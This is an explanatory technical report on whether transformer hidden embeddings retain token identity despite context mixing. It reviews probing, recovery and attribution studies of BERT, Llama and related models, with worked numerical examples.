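# Semantic similarity and geometric distance in the hidden embeddings of transformers

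## The question: how a word can be mixed with others and still be recognised

A transformer is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and revises those vectors layer by layer. Each vector initially represents one word or piece of a word, and by the last layer it also carries information about the surrounding text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation, and most language models now use some version of it. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied how much information about the original word the vectors retain in BERT, a language model from Google. The results raised the question of whether the distance between two such vectors reflects the meanings of the words, and whether that could explain why the words remain recognisable.

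### From a word to a vector

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) give "cious", "ing" and "pre" as typical pieces. A common word such as "is" often has its own token. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens.

The model stores one learned vector for each entry in the vocabulary. That vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so the model adds another vector for the position. In Phuong and Hutter's notation, the token at position $t$ receives

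$$e = W_e[:, x[t]] + W_p[:, t]$$

where $x[t]$ is the token's number in the vocabulary, $W_e$ holds the token vectors and $W_p$ holds the position vectors. Without the second term the model would have no access to word order. BERT adds a further vector that marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second of two passages, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe. The sum is the input embedding. In the smaller published version, BERT-base, it consists of 768 numbers. Two occurrences of "bank" in one text therefore have different input embeddings, although they share the same token vector.

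### What happens in a layer

BERT-base has twelve layers, and each contains an attention step followed by a feed-forward step.

For attention, the model computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. Each comes from the current vector by a learned linear map. To update one position, the model takes the dot product of that position's query $q$ with the key $k_s$ at each position $s$, divides by the square root of the key's dimension $d$, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

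$$\alpha_s = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the scaled scores for "bank" are 2 for "bank" itself, 1 for "river" and 0 for "the". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Other words therefore get about a third of the weight in a single step. BERT-base runs twelve of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in every layer and combines their outputs with another linear map.

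Attention is the only step that passes information from one position to another, so all context mixing (adding information from other tokens to a token's vector) happens there.

The model then adds the output of attention to the input vector. This residual connection carries the token's own vector forward directly, whereas the other tokens' vectors contribute only after the value and output maps have transformed them. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and scales and shifts each component by learned amounts. The feed-forward step applies two linear maps, with a non-linear function between them, to each position separately. The model adds the result to the step's input and normalises again. The vector at a token's position after any given layer is that token's hidden embedding, also called a hidden state or contextual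 embedding.

The order of these operations varies. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) gives the name "post-LN" to the original order, which BERT follows: add first, then normalise the sum. GPT-2, an OpenAI model, normalises only the copy of the vector that enters each step and leaves the running sum alone. For models of this "pre-norm" type, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes out what follows. With the attention and feed-forward updates of each layer gathered into one term, the hidden embedding after layer $\ell$ is

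$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \Delta h^{(\ell')}$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the input embedding. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream and credit this view to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

In a pre-norm model, every later hidden embedding is a sum that includes the input embedding as one of its terms. In BERT the input embedding enters the sum too, but 24 successive normalisations rescale it along with everything else. In either case, it may not be possible to recover the input embedding from the sum, just as someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 12 cannot tell what they are. Later updates can also cancel the input embedding or be so much larger that it has little effect on the sum.

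### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder, so every position can attend to every other. GPT models are decoders, which use a mask to set the score of every later position to minus infinity, making its weight zero. In the phrase "the bank of the river", BERT's hidden embedding of "bank" can draw on "river", but GPT's cannot. To find out which kind of bank GPT has represented, a reader has to look at a later position. The first token of a GPT text receives no context from other tokens in any layer.

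BERT and GPT are also trained on different tasks. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict 15% of the tokens in each text. They replaced 80% of these tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. A hidden embedding that still shows which token went in helps with predicting the unchanged tokens, but for the random ones BERT has to use the context. GPT predicts the next token at each position, so its last hidden embedding has to help predict the token after the one that went in. There is therefore no strong reason to expect a finding about word identity in BERT to carry over to GPT unchanged.

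### Two measures of distance

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points: square the differences between their coordinates, add them up and take the root. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which one obtains by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and it ignores length altogether. (Cosine distance is usually 1 minus this value.)

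The two can disagree about which neighbour is nearest. Take the vector (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3, and compare it with three others:

| Vector | Cosine similarity to (1, 2, 2) | Euclidean distance from (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 4) | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| (2, −2, 1) | 0.00 | 4.24 |

The closest vector by cosine similarity is (2, 4, 4), which points in the same direction but is twice as long. The closest by Euclidean distance is (2, 1, 2).

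Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance agree on which vectors are closest when all the vectors have the same length, because the squared Euclidean distance is then a fixed multiple of 1 minus the cosine. Layer normalisation brings BERT's hidden embeddings closer to equal length. It gives every 768-component vector a length of √768, or about 27.7, before applying a learned scaling and shift, which can make the lengths differ again. The running sum in a pre-norm model is not constrained in this way, so the choice of measure can matter more there.

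### The puzzle

Brunner and colleagues measured two things in the same model. The first was token identifiability, which is whether an observer can recover the input token from its hidden embedding, given a stated set of candidates. To test this, they trained a linear map, called a linear probe, to turn hidden embeddings back into input embeddings, then used a nearest-neighbour lookup to pick the candidate whose vector was closest to the result. The second was the own share, the part of a hidden embedding that a given method attributes to the token at the same position.

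BERT mixes context so heavily that an input token typically contributes only a small share of its own embedding in the last layer. Most input tokens can still be recovered from that layer.

Brunner and colleagues called this a "seeming contradiction" and suggested looking for the answer in the hidden embedding space. They asked, "is there a relation between semantics and geometric distance for hidden embeddings?" Their second question, "Are some embedding dimensions more important than others?", has had less attention than it deserves. In their conclusion, they wrote that mixing and identifiability are "not necessarily at odds", since a token can gather information from its context and still keep the essence of the original word.

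A token can be recoverable even when it accounts for only a small share of its hidden embedding. In a hidden embedding with two coordinates, the first might be a number $x$ from the token itself and the second $9y$, where $y$ comes from the context. A method that compares how strongly the vector responds to each input assigns the token a share of one tenth, yet the token can be read directly from the first coordinate. A small share therefore does not by itself make recovery surprising. The example does not explain how a real model, which is not designed to put token and context in separate coordinates, keeps its tokens distinguishable.

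### Four candidate explanations

This report groups the possible answers into four explanations, which Brunner and colleagues did not list. The word-region and separate-directions explanations build on ideas in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019).

The most direct answer to the first question is the closeness explanation, according to which tokens stay recoverable because attention mixes in vectors that are related in meaning and already nearby, which moves each token's vector only a little. Coenen and colleagues note that Word2Vec, an earlier system with a single fixed vector for each word, also places related words near each other. Similar words, such as "cup" and "mug", denote like things, whereas related words, such as "cup" and "coffee", belong to the same situations. Related words occur together in sentences far more reliably than similar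 ones, so the closeness explanation depends on related words having nearby vectors.

Closeness between two mixed tokens helps the lookup rule out unrelated candidates, but it doesn't help tell the two apart. Suppose a token's vector $a$ takes in a share $\lambda$ of a neighbour's vector $b$, giving $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda b$. The distance from this mixture to $a$ is $\lambda$ times the distance between $a$ and $b$, and its distance to $b$ is $(1-\lambda)$ times that distance. The mixture is therefore nearer to whichever token has the larger share, however close the two were. Closeness helps against unrelated candidates because the mixture is never further from $a$ than $b$ is. When the lookup fails, then, the wrongly recovered token should be related in meaning to the right one, such as "coffee" for "cup", and seldom "Tuesday". Evidence against the explanation would be that tokens in a list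 of randomly drawn words, with just as much mixing, are as easy to recover as tokens in ordinary sentences.

The word-region explanation holds that context can move a word's vector a long way, whatever the context words mean, but the vector stays within a region that belongs to that word. Here a word is a written form, such as "bank", which can have several senses, such as the edge of a river or a place that keeps money. If the explanation is right, the hidden embeddings of "bank" from a thousand different sentences should lie closer to one another than to those of any other word, with the senses forming smaller regions inside the word's region. It would count against the explanation if, at a layer where the token is still recoverable, "bank" in the river sense regularly lay closer to "shore" than to "bank" in the money sense.

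Distance in the full space may be the wrong thing to measure, which bears on the second of Brunner and colleagues' questions. In the separate-directions explanation, a word's identity is held in directions that context mixing largely leaves alone. Coenen and colleagues similarly suggested that BERT's geometry may break into several linear subspaces, with separate ones for different syntactic and semantic information. (A subspace is the set of points reachable by moving in a limited number of directions.) *Talking Heads*, a paper on how the layers of language models communicate, also describes models that write features into small subspaces for later layers to read.

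For example, if "cup" enters as (1, 2, 2) and mixing turns it into (1, 6, −1), the hidden embedding is 5 units from "cup" but only 3.3 from another candidate, "road", at (4, 5, 0). Cosine similarity is also higher for "road" (0.86) than for "cup" (0.59). But a linear map that keeps only the first coordinate still identifies "cup", because mixing left that coordinate at 1, while the first coordinate of "road" is 4. The explanation would be supported by a small set of directions from which a linear probe can read the token, and which hardly change when the same token appears in a different context. It would fail if a change of context disturbed every direction that carries the token's identity as much as it disturbed the rest of the vector.

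The measurement explanation is that the conflict arises only from how researchers measure mixing and identifiability. Brunner and colleagues had the lookup pick the right token from those in the same input, which is far easier than picking it from a vocabulary of 30,000. Their measure of mixing uses gradients, which record how strongly a hidden embedding would respond to a very small change in each input. This is a linear approximation, and a vector's sensitivity to a token may differ from how much of that token it contains. A sharp fall in recovery when the lookup searches the whole vocabulary would support this explanation. The puzzle would be real if recovery stayed high in that test and measures of mixing built on other principles also showed that tokens contribute only a small share of their own hidden embeddings.

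These explanations can be true together. Words might keep to their own regions because mixing leaves some directions unaffected, and closeness might matter in some layers but not others. The closeness explanation is the easiest to test directly, though, because it alone requires the meaning of the surrounding words to affect whether a token can be recovered.

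## Recovering the input token from a hidden embedding

In a recovery test, researchers take the hidden embedding at one position and try to identify the input token at that position. Their success rate depends on whether they can transform the vector first and on how many candidate tokens they choose from. Brunner and colleagues reported a high recovery rate for BERT, using a fairly lenient version of the test. Later studies of other models used stricter versions and found less uniform results.

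### The test on BERT

Brunner and colleagues used BERT-base and 408 sentence pairs from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, in which the two sentences of a pair are often rewordings of each other. The pairs contain 21,723 tokens in all. The test had four steps:

1. Run each pair through BERT, and store the input embedding of every token and its hidden embedding after each of the twelve layers.
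2. For one layer, train a map that turns a hidden embedding into a vector as close as possible to the input embedding at the same position.
3. Apply the map to hidden embeddings from pairs that played no part in the training.
4. Compare each result with all the input embeddings in the same pair and pick the closest.

With $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden embedding at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $h_j^{(0)}$ for the input embedding at position $j$ and $g_\ell$ for the map, the lookup picks the position

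$$\hat{\jmath} = \arg\min_j \ \mathrm{dist}\left(g_\ell(h_i^{(\ell)}),\ h_j^{(0)}\right)$$

and succeeds if $\hat{\jmath} = i$. The researchers trained on 70% of the pairs, used 15% to decide when to stop and tested on the other 15%, and they did this ten times with different splits. They tried two kinds of map, a plain linear one and a small neural network with 1,000 hidden units, and trained each with cosine distance and with Euclidean distance. As a baseline, they also did the lookup with no map at all.

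Without a map, hidden embeddings stayed close to their own input embeddings up to about layer 4, and recovery then fell steadily. With the linear map and cosine distance, the lookup still found 93% of the tokens after the last layer. The neural network did about as well as the linear map when both used cosine distance, so a simple linear map is enough to extract the information that identifies the token.

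Euclidean distance gave weaker results. At layer 11 the neural network recovered 82% of the tokens with the full training set and 80% with four fifths of it, which suggests that more data would not have closed the gap. Brunner and colleagues conjectured that BERT stores most of the identity information in the angle of the vectors and little in their length.

The simplest closeness explanation, that mixing moves a vector only a little, fits the first four layers. In the last layers, the untrained baseline often fails because many hidden embeddings lie nearer to another token's input embedding than to their own, but a trained linear map can still recover most of these tokens. Mixing may not have caused all of this movement. If a layer rotated every vector in the same way, the baseline would fail even with no mixing, and a linear map would recover every token.

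The researchers also trained a map on one layer and applied it to the others. A map from layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of the tokens at layers 11 and 12. A map from layer 12 recovered 94% at its own layer and, with small exceptions, did better the earlier the layer. Many directions may carry a token's identity, with later layers disturbing some of them. A map trained on an early layer would then do worse on later layers because it relies on all of these directions. One trained on a late layer would work throughout, since it relies only on the directions that survive, which are also present in earlier layers. The separate-directions explanation predicts this pattern, but the experiment did not identify any such directions.

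Even a map from layer 11 did much worse at layer 12. Brunner and colleagues suspected that the cause was BERT's second training task, judging whether one passage follows another. That task uses only the vector of a special marker at the start of the input, so it constrains the last layer's vectors at other positions less. When they trained BERT further on two tasks that use the same marker, Euclidean lookup from layer 11 to layer 12 became markedly worse, while lookup by cosine distance changed much less.

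In another variant, the map's target was a neighbouring token, up to three positions to the left or right. This worked to some extent, but far less well than recovering the token at the same position, and it got worse with distance and in deeper layers. A hidden embedding therefore contains some information about nearby words, but it is not an even blend of them.

### How hard was the test?

The lookup chose among about 58 candidates on average, so random guessing would have been right 1.7% of the time. The 93% recovery rate is weak evidence of how well the lookup would do with BERT's whole vocabulary as candidates, because the drop would depend on how the errors arise.

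Suppose first that each wrong candidate independently has the same small probability $p$ of lying closer than the right one. With $n$ candidates, the lookup then succeeds with probability

$$(1-p)^{\,n-1}$$

A success rate of 93% with 58 candidates implies that $p$ is about 0.0013. With 1,000 candidates, the success rate would be 28%, and with 30,000 it would be practically zero. But if 93% of the mapped vectors land so near their targets that no other token in the vocabulary is closer, and the other 7% land far away, adding candidates would make no difference. Real errors will lie somewhere between these two cases, and the published figures for BERT don't show where.

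The other difficulty is that the map's target is the full input embedding, which includes the position and passage vectors. Every candidate in an input has a different position, so a map that recovered the position perfectly, but nothing about the word, would score 100%.

Brunner and colleagues replied to this by citing Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), who found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. Tokens remain largely recoverable long after that layer, so they argued that position cannot be the only thing that identifies them. This is a fair point, but any positional information that remains could still help, since even a rough position would narrow 58 candidates to a handful.

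The repeated words in the corpus suggest that some positional information survives. One input that the researchers print is a pair of sentences about a foodservice pie business, in which about three quarters of the tokens occur more than once. Two copies of "strategy", for example, share a token vector and differ only in position and passage. The definition of a successful recovery, read literally, counts the wrong copy as an error. A lookup that identified every word but had no information about its position or passage would have to guess between copies, and in this example it would be right only about 60% of the time. If other pairs are similar, a rate of 93% requires some information about position or passage.

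The researchers repeated the experiment on two other collections, with similar results. One of them, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, consists of short single sentences, where repetition should be less of an issue. But its inputs average only 11 tokens, which raises the chance level to 9%.

The measurement explanation therefore has some support. The test shows that BERT's last layer distinguishes the positions in an input and links each to its own input embedding, but not that an observer could name the word without a short list of candidates.

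### Kept from the input or predicted from the context

The other words in a sentence often reveal a token, and BERT is trained to use them to predict it. A token can therefore be recoverable even if its own vector did not survive the mixing well.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared three training tasks while holding the architecture and the data fixed. They trained six-layer transformers to translate English into German, to predict the next token, as GPT does, or to fill in masked tokens, as BERT does. They then took several million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped the hidden embeddings at each layer into 10,000 clusters. From these they estimated the mutual information between token $T$ and cluster $C$:

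$$I(T;C) = H(T) - H(T \mid C)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the token before one knows the cluster, and $H(T \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A high value means that the cluster largely reveals the token.

In the next-token model, this information fell from layer to layer. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less. In the masked model, it fell at first and then rose again in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues described this as two phases, in which the model first encodes the context and then reconstructs the token. They inferred that the regained information came from other positions. This inference isn't conclusive, because the estimate is based on clusters and would also rise if a layer made the tokens easier to separate without adding new information.

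A second experiment strengthens the inference. BERT-style training replaces some words with random tokens, and Voita and colleagues looked only at these tokens. In higher layers, the hidden embeddings contained less information about the random input token and more about the original word that the model had to guess, so the top layers hold a prediction, at least at these positions.

Brunner and colleagues tested BERT on ordinary sentences, where the input token is also the correct prediction. Their test therefore cannot distinguish a token retained in the embedding from one predicted from context. Part of their 93% recovery rate may come from such prediction, in which case mixing helps recovery at the top of the network. None of the four explanations accounts for this possibility. Testing sentences with randomly substituted words would show how much of the rate depends on prediction.

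Their results also differ in shape from the masked model's curve. In BERT, the trained map recovered gradually fewer tokens with depth, and recovery did not improve again in the top layers. The two methods measure different things, since clusters depend on raw distance while a trained map can use whichever directions help recover the token. A token in the middle layers may therefore be hard to identify by distance but still easy to recover with a map.

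Reading a token from a hidden embedding does not prove that the same token was the input at that position. Newer models provide a more striking example of this. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gave text split into single characters to models trained on ordinary tokens. The researchers then listed the entries in the model's table of input vectors that were closest to the hidden embeddings. These entries included between 51.1% and 96.8% of the ordinary word tokens, depending on the model and the dataset. The models had assembled these tokens from their letters.

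### Searching the whole vocabulary

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) used linear probes that scored every vocabulary entry, rather than a short list of candidates, and took the highest-scoring entry as the answer. They studied two decoders from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Separate probes predicted the token at the same position as the hidden embedding, each of the three tokens before it, and the one after it. They trained the probes on a 428,000-token sample of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

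On ordinary text from the same collection, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the next token rose. This matches the pattern in the next-token model that Voita and colleagues trained five years earlier.

The decline was far more abrupt at the last token of a name or word that spans several tokens, such as "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At these last tokens, the probes lost the ability to recover the current token and the ones before it within the early layers. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. They found it in the subjects of 5,063 factual prompts, in names from Wikipedia articles and in about 80,000 Wikipedia words that the tokenizer had split.

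The researchers found evidence that the drop was not caused by the probes seeing too few names in training. The drop was much smaller for the first and middle tokens of the same names, and sequences from the names were about as frequent in the training data as other sequences.

They then turned the effect into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens. It rests on how far the probability that a probe gives to the correct token falls between layer 1 and layer 9. Let $D_{\text{last}}$ be this fall for the sequence's last token, read at its own position. At every position in the sequence, the probes also look for the two tokens before it. $D_{\text{in}}$ adds up the falls for those that belong to the sequence, and $D_{\text{out}}$ adds up the falls for those that come before it. The score is

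$$\frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n+1}$$

A sequence scores highly when its last token can no longer be recovered from that token's hidden embedding, and when the embeddings of its tokens lose information about one another but keep information about the text before the sequence.

On Wikipedia text, split words or names made up 44.9% of the sequences that this method extracted from Llama-2-7b, but only 5% of those from Llama-3-8b. The method missed nearly all the split words and names in both models. Some of the other sequences were set phrases or pieces of code, which a larger vocabulary might lead a model to treat as units. The probe results are good evidence that erasure happens, but the score is much less convincing as a detector of words.

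Feucht and colleagues interpret erasure as a sign that the model replaces arbitrary pieces with a representation of the whole word. If they are right, the word-region explanation needs a small correction, because the region would belong to the word "northeastern" and the last piece, "astern", would have no lasting region of its own. The closeness explanation fits the evidence less well. The pieces of a split word or name are often unrelated in meaning, so it predicts poor recovery wherever they mix. But a middle piece also takes in unrelated pieces, and it remains much easier to recover than the last one. Recovery seems to depend more on what the model is building at a position than on how related the mixed pieces are.

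A more recent paper, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026), uses a probe closer in design to the one used on BERT. It applies the probe to Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, a decoder from Google, each with and without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. It also tests two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which produce a single vector for a whole text for uses such as search.

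At each layer, the probe applies a learned linear map and a constant shift to the hidden embedding:

$$z = W_\ell h + b_\ell$$

It then compares $z$ by cosine similarity with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. The training starts with $W_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and a weak penalty discourages it from moving far away:

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE},\ell} + \lambda\,\lVert W_\ell - I\rVert_F^2$$

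The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the correct token a low probability. The second is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $W_\ell$ and those of the identity matrix, multiplied by $\lambda = 10^{-6}$. Rizwan and colleagues trained the probes on 50-token passages from Wikipedia. Like the BERT test, this one uses a linear map and cosine distance. It avoids both weaknesses of the earlier test because its target is the token's own vector with no position added, and it excludes no candidate in advance.

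The probe identified tokens very accurately in the earliest layers. Accuracy then fell to a low point around the middle of the network, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end. The dip appeared in every family of models. The mask that stops a position from attending to later ones cannot be the cause, because the dip also appeared in KaLM, a model whose makers had removed that mask.

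The dip is hard to reconcile with any account in which the token's identity survives every layer, although the identity may still be present in a form that the linear probe can't recover. But a linear map was enough for BERT in the easier test, and here it did noticeably worse at mid-depth. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from the larger set of candidates and how much from the models, because neither team ran the other's version of the test.

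The partial recovery afterwards is just as puzzling. A late revival makes sense in a masked model, which has to output the current word, but a decoder has to output the next one. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the final decline to this objective but don't explain why the current token should first become easier to read again. Feucht and colleagues reported no such revival in their Llama models, where the decline on ordinary text was gradual. Their probes could learn a separate set of weights for each vocabulary entry, whereas the newer probes have to match the model's own input vectors. Late layers might realign hidden embeddings with those vectors without making the tokens any easier for probes like Feucht and colleagues' to read. No one seems to have tested this by running both kinds of probe on the same model.

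The same study found no sign that a word's meaning replaces its identity in the middle layers. Performance on most tests of sentence meaning stagnated or got worse across the layers where input tokens were hardest to recover.

### Which token turns up when recovery fails

If the closeness explanation is right, a failed lookup should return a word related to the correct one, such as "coffee" for "cup". No published study appears to have sorted the errors of a recovery test by meaning, but there are four pieces of indirect evidence.

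The most vivid is a single example. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, used a BERT model that had received further training to classify film reviews. Without any trained map, they listed the vocabulary entries whose input vectors had the highest cosine similarity to a hidden embedding. For the word "ashamed" in one review, the list changed as follows. (BERT puts an opening marker before a text and a separator marker after it.)

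| Layer | Five closest vocabulary entries, closest first |
|---|---|
| Input | ashamed, embarrassed, proud, shame, afraid |
| 6 | ashamed, shame, embarrassed, sorry, embarrassment |
| 9 | ashamed, separator marker, shame, embarrassed, bad |
| 10 | separator marker, ashamed, shame, poor, embarrassed |
| 11 | separator marker, opening marker, later, is, and |
| 12 | separator marker, 2005, courses, 1985, productive |

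The correct word ranks first up to layer 9. The separator marker enters the list at layer 8, but the other candidates up to that point are words related to "ashamed". Most of these were already neighbours of "ashamed" at the input, so they reflect the table of token vectors more than the effect of attention. When the lookup fails, it returns the separator marker, and by layer 12 nothing on the list relates to shame. The lookup eventually fails for most of the review's other words too, often returning "scenery" or "planned". This repetition would make sense if the last layer's vectors all pointed in much the same direction, a problem that a trained map could correct. The extra training may also have disturbed the last layers. The example covers only one word in one review, so it can only illustrate how unrelated errors might arise.

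Conti and colleagues also replaced tokens with their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and measured the effect in 500 reviews. The distance between the original and altered hidden embeddings grew with depth until the last layer, where it shrank. Tokens that start close together can therefore move apart, which may make them easier to distinguish.

Voita and colleagues tested confusion more systematically. For each of 100 words, they collected 1,000 occurrences, along with 9,000 occurrences of the ten tokens nearest to that word at the input. They then counted how many of an occurrence's nearest neighbours were the same word. The results closely matched their information curves. In a plot of "is", "are", "was" and "were", the four words became mixed in the translation and next-token models and separated again in the masked model. Similar words do get confused, but the experiment cannot show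 that they are more confusable than unrelated words, because it had no comparison group of unrelated words.

A third study, *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Ghader and Monz, 2019), searched for neighbours without preselecting candidates. It took hidden embeddings from the top layer of translation encoders and found the ten closest hidden embeddings elsewhere in 100,000 sentences. According to WordNet, a database of word relations, 67% of the English neighbours were directly related to the original word. The figure for German, using WordNet's German counterpart, was 74%. Only 37% of the English neighbours and 33% of the German ones were also among the word's ten nearest at the input, so most entered the top ten only after encoding.

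This supports the closeness explanation less than it first appears to. The count covered synonyms, opposites, and broader or narrower terms, which are similar words, but the explanation depends on related words, such as "cup" and "coffee". WordNet also lists a word among its own synonyms, and if the count did the same, other occurrences of the same word would have raised the figures.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) comes closest to a study of actual errors. Słowikowski and Majewski reconstructed ten-token texts from GPT-2's last layer by searching for inputs that would reproduce the hidden embeddings, and they examined which tokens the search got wrong. Most were very common function words, whose input vectors lie in crowded parts of the space. The search recovered words with more content almost perfectly. At the first error in a text, the correct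 token was usually among the closest candidates.

The wrong tokens in these near-misses were close to the correct ones at the input, but the researchers did not check whether they were related in meaning. The errors were also partly due to the search procedure, since a wider and longer search removed most of them. Still, crowding is a simpler explanation than similar meaning. On this explanation, the search fails on a function word because many other vectors lie nearby, whatever their tokens mean. Frequent tokens also changed more from layer to layer than rare ones in the translation and next-token models of Voita and colleagues, which would make them harder to recover.

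A direct test would not be hard to run. It would measure how related each wrongly recovered token is to the correct one, and compare that with how related the correct token is to other tokens of similar frequency that the lookup could have picked. The set of candidates also needs care. In the design used on BERT, every possible error comes from the same pair of sentences, so the wrong token will often be related to the correct one by chance.

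## Measuring how much context is mixed in

A recovery test shows whether an observer can identify a token, but not how much of its hidden embedding came from other tokens. Estimates of this share for a single layer of BERT-base range from 19% to 97%, mainly because researchers count different components of the layer. Estimates for one layer also differ from estimates for all twelve together, and the puzzle concerns all twelve.

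### Sensitivity to each input token

Brunner and colleagues call their gradient-based measure of mixing Hidden Token Attribution. For position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the method computes the gradient of $h_i^{(\ell)}$ with respect to the input embedding $h_j^{(0)}$ of every token $j$. Both vectors have 768 components, so each gradient is a table of 768 × 768 rates of change. The method reduces this table to a single size, its L2 norm, and divides by the sum of the sizes for all tokens in the input:

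$$c_{ij}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial h_i^{(\ell)} / \partial h_j^{(0)} \right\rVert_2}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial h_i^{(\ell)} / \partial h_k^{(0)} \right\rVert_2}$$

The shares for one hidden embedding add up to 1, and the token's own share is $c_{ii}^{(\ell)}$. Brunner and colleagues chose a norm, which has no sign, because they wanted to measure each token's total influence, whether or not it favoured a particular decision by the model.

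They applied the method to the sentence pairs from their recovery test. In the table below, the first and last number columns are their results. The two between them are calculated from those results, assuming an input of average length (58 tokens).

| After layer | Median own share | Average share of each other token | Own share compared with that average | Cases where another token has a larger share |
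|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 1.2% | 25 times | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 1.5% | 10 times | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 1.6% | 7 times | 30% |

If all 58 tokens contributed equally, each would contribute 1.7%. After the last layer, the token at the same position contributes 10.7%, which leaves 89.3% for the other 57 tokens, or about 1.6% each. Although its share is small, this token still has nearly seven times the influence of an average other token.

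However, the factor of seven depends on the length of the input. Brunner and colleagues found only slightly larger own shares in the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, where the average input has 11 tokens. Even if a token's own share were 20%, the other ten tokens would contribute 8% each on average, and the factor would fall to 2.5.

Most of the context comes from nearby tokens, and the immediate neighbours contribute the most at every depth. Tokens more than ten positions away gain influence in the later layers. In one sentence the researchers traced, "strategy" drew mainly on "growth", and "he" drew mainly on "said". The words in each pair tend to occur together, and the closeness explanation depends on such words having vectors near each other.

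From about layer 4 onwards, a word's own input token contributes a larger share of its hidden embedding for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs than for determiners, prepositions and conjunctions.

### Outweighed but still recovered

For most tokens, the token itself has the largest influence on its hidden embedding, so it is not very surprising that a lookup can recover it. The difficult cases are those where another token has more influence. Brunner and colleagues point out that at every layer these cases outnumber the tokens that the lookup fails to recover. After the last layer, another token has more influence than the original in 30% of cases, but the best linear map misses only 7% of tokens. Even if every miss were among that 30%, the map would still recover the original in the rest of those cases, which make up 23% of all tokens.

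This counts against the closeness explanation, because in a simple mixture the lookup should return the token with the larger share. But a layer transforms the neighbour's vector before adding it, so a trained linear map may be able to separate the two contributions even when the neighbour's is larger, as the separate-directions explanation would predict. Prediction from the context may also explain some of these cases.

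The gradient method can mislead because a large gradient does not always mean a large contribution. Suppose one component of a hidden embedding is $3x + y$, where $x$ comes from the token itself and $y$ from the context. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the own share is 75% whatever the values of $x$ and $y$. But if $x$ is 0.1 and $y$ is 10, the token supplies only 0.3 of the total of 10.3, or 3%. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) criticise the method in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* because a gradient leaves out the size of the input.

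A gradient can also reflect influence that transfers no content. If a small change to "river" makes "bank" attend more to "the", the hidden embedding of "bank" changes even though no more of "river" has entered it. However, the gradient accounts for every component of every layer, including the feed-forward steps, and doesn't require an assumption about how much the residual connection matters. Other methods have struggled with both.

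### The mixing ratio in a single layer

Kobayashi and colleagues measured contributions directly. They took the attention step of one layer, together with its residual connection and normalisation. Once the model has computed its attention weights, the output of this step is exactly a sum of vectors, one for each token, plus a constant. They added up the vectors from all other positions to get $\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}$. The remaining vector, $\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i}$, contains what the position receives from itself, through attention and through the residual connection. The mixing ratio compares their lengths:

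$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert + \lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

A ratio of 0.5 means that the layer mixes in as much as it preserves. The researchers computed the average ratio for 992 Wikipedia passages and compared it with the results of cruder methods. RoBERTa is a later model of the same type as BERT.

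| What the method counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Actual vectors, including the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
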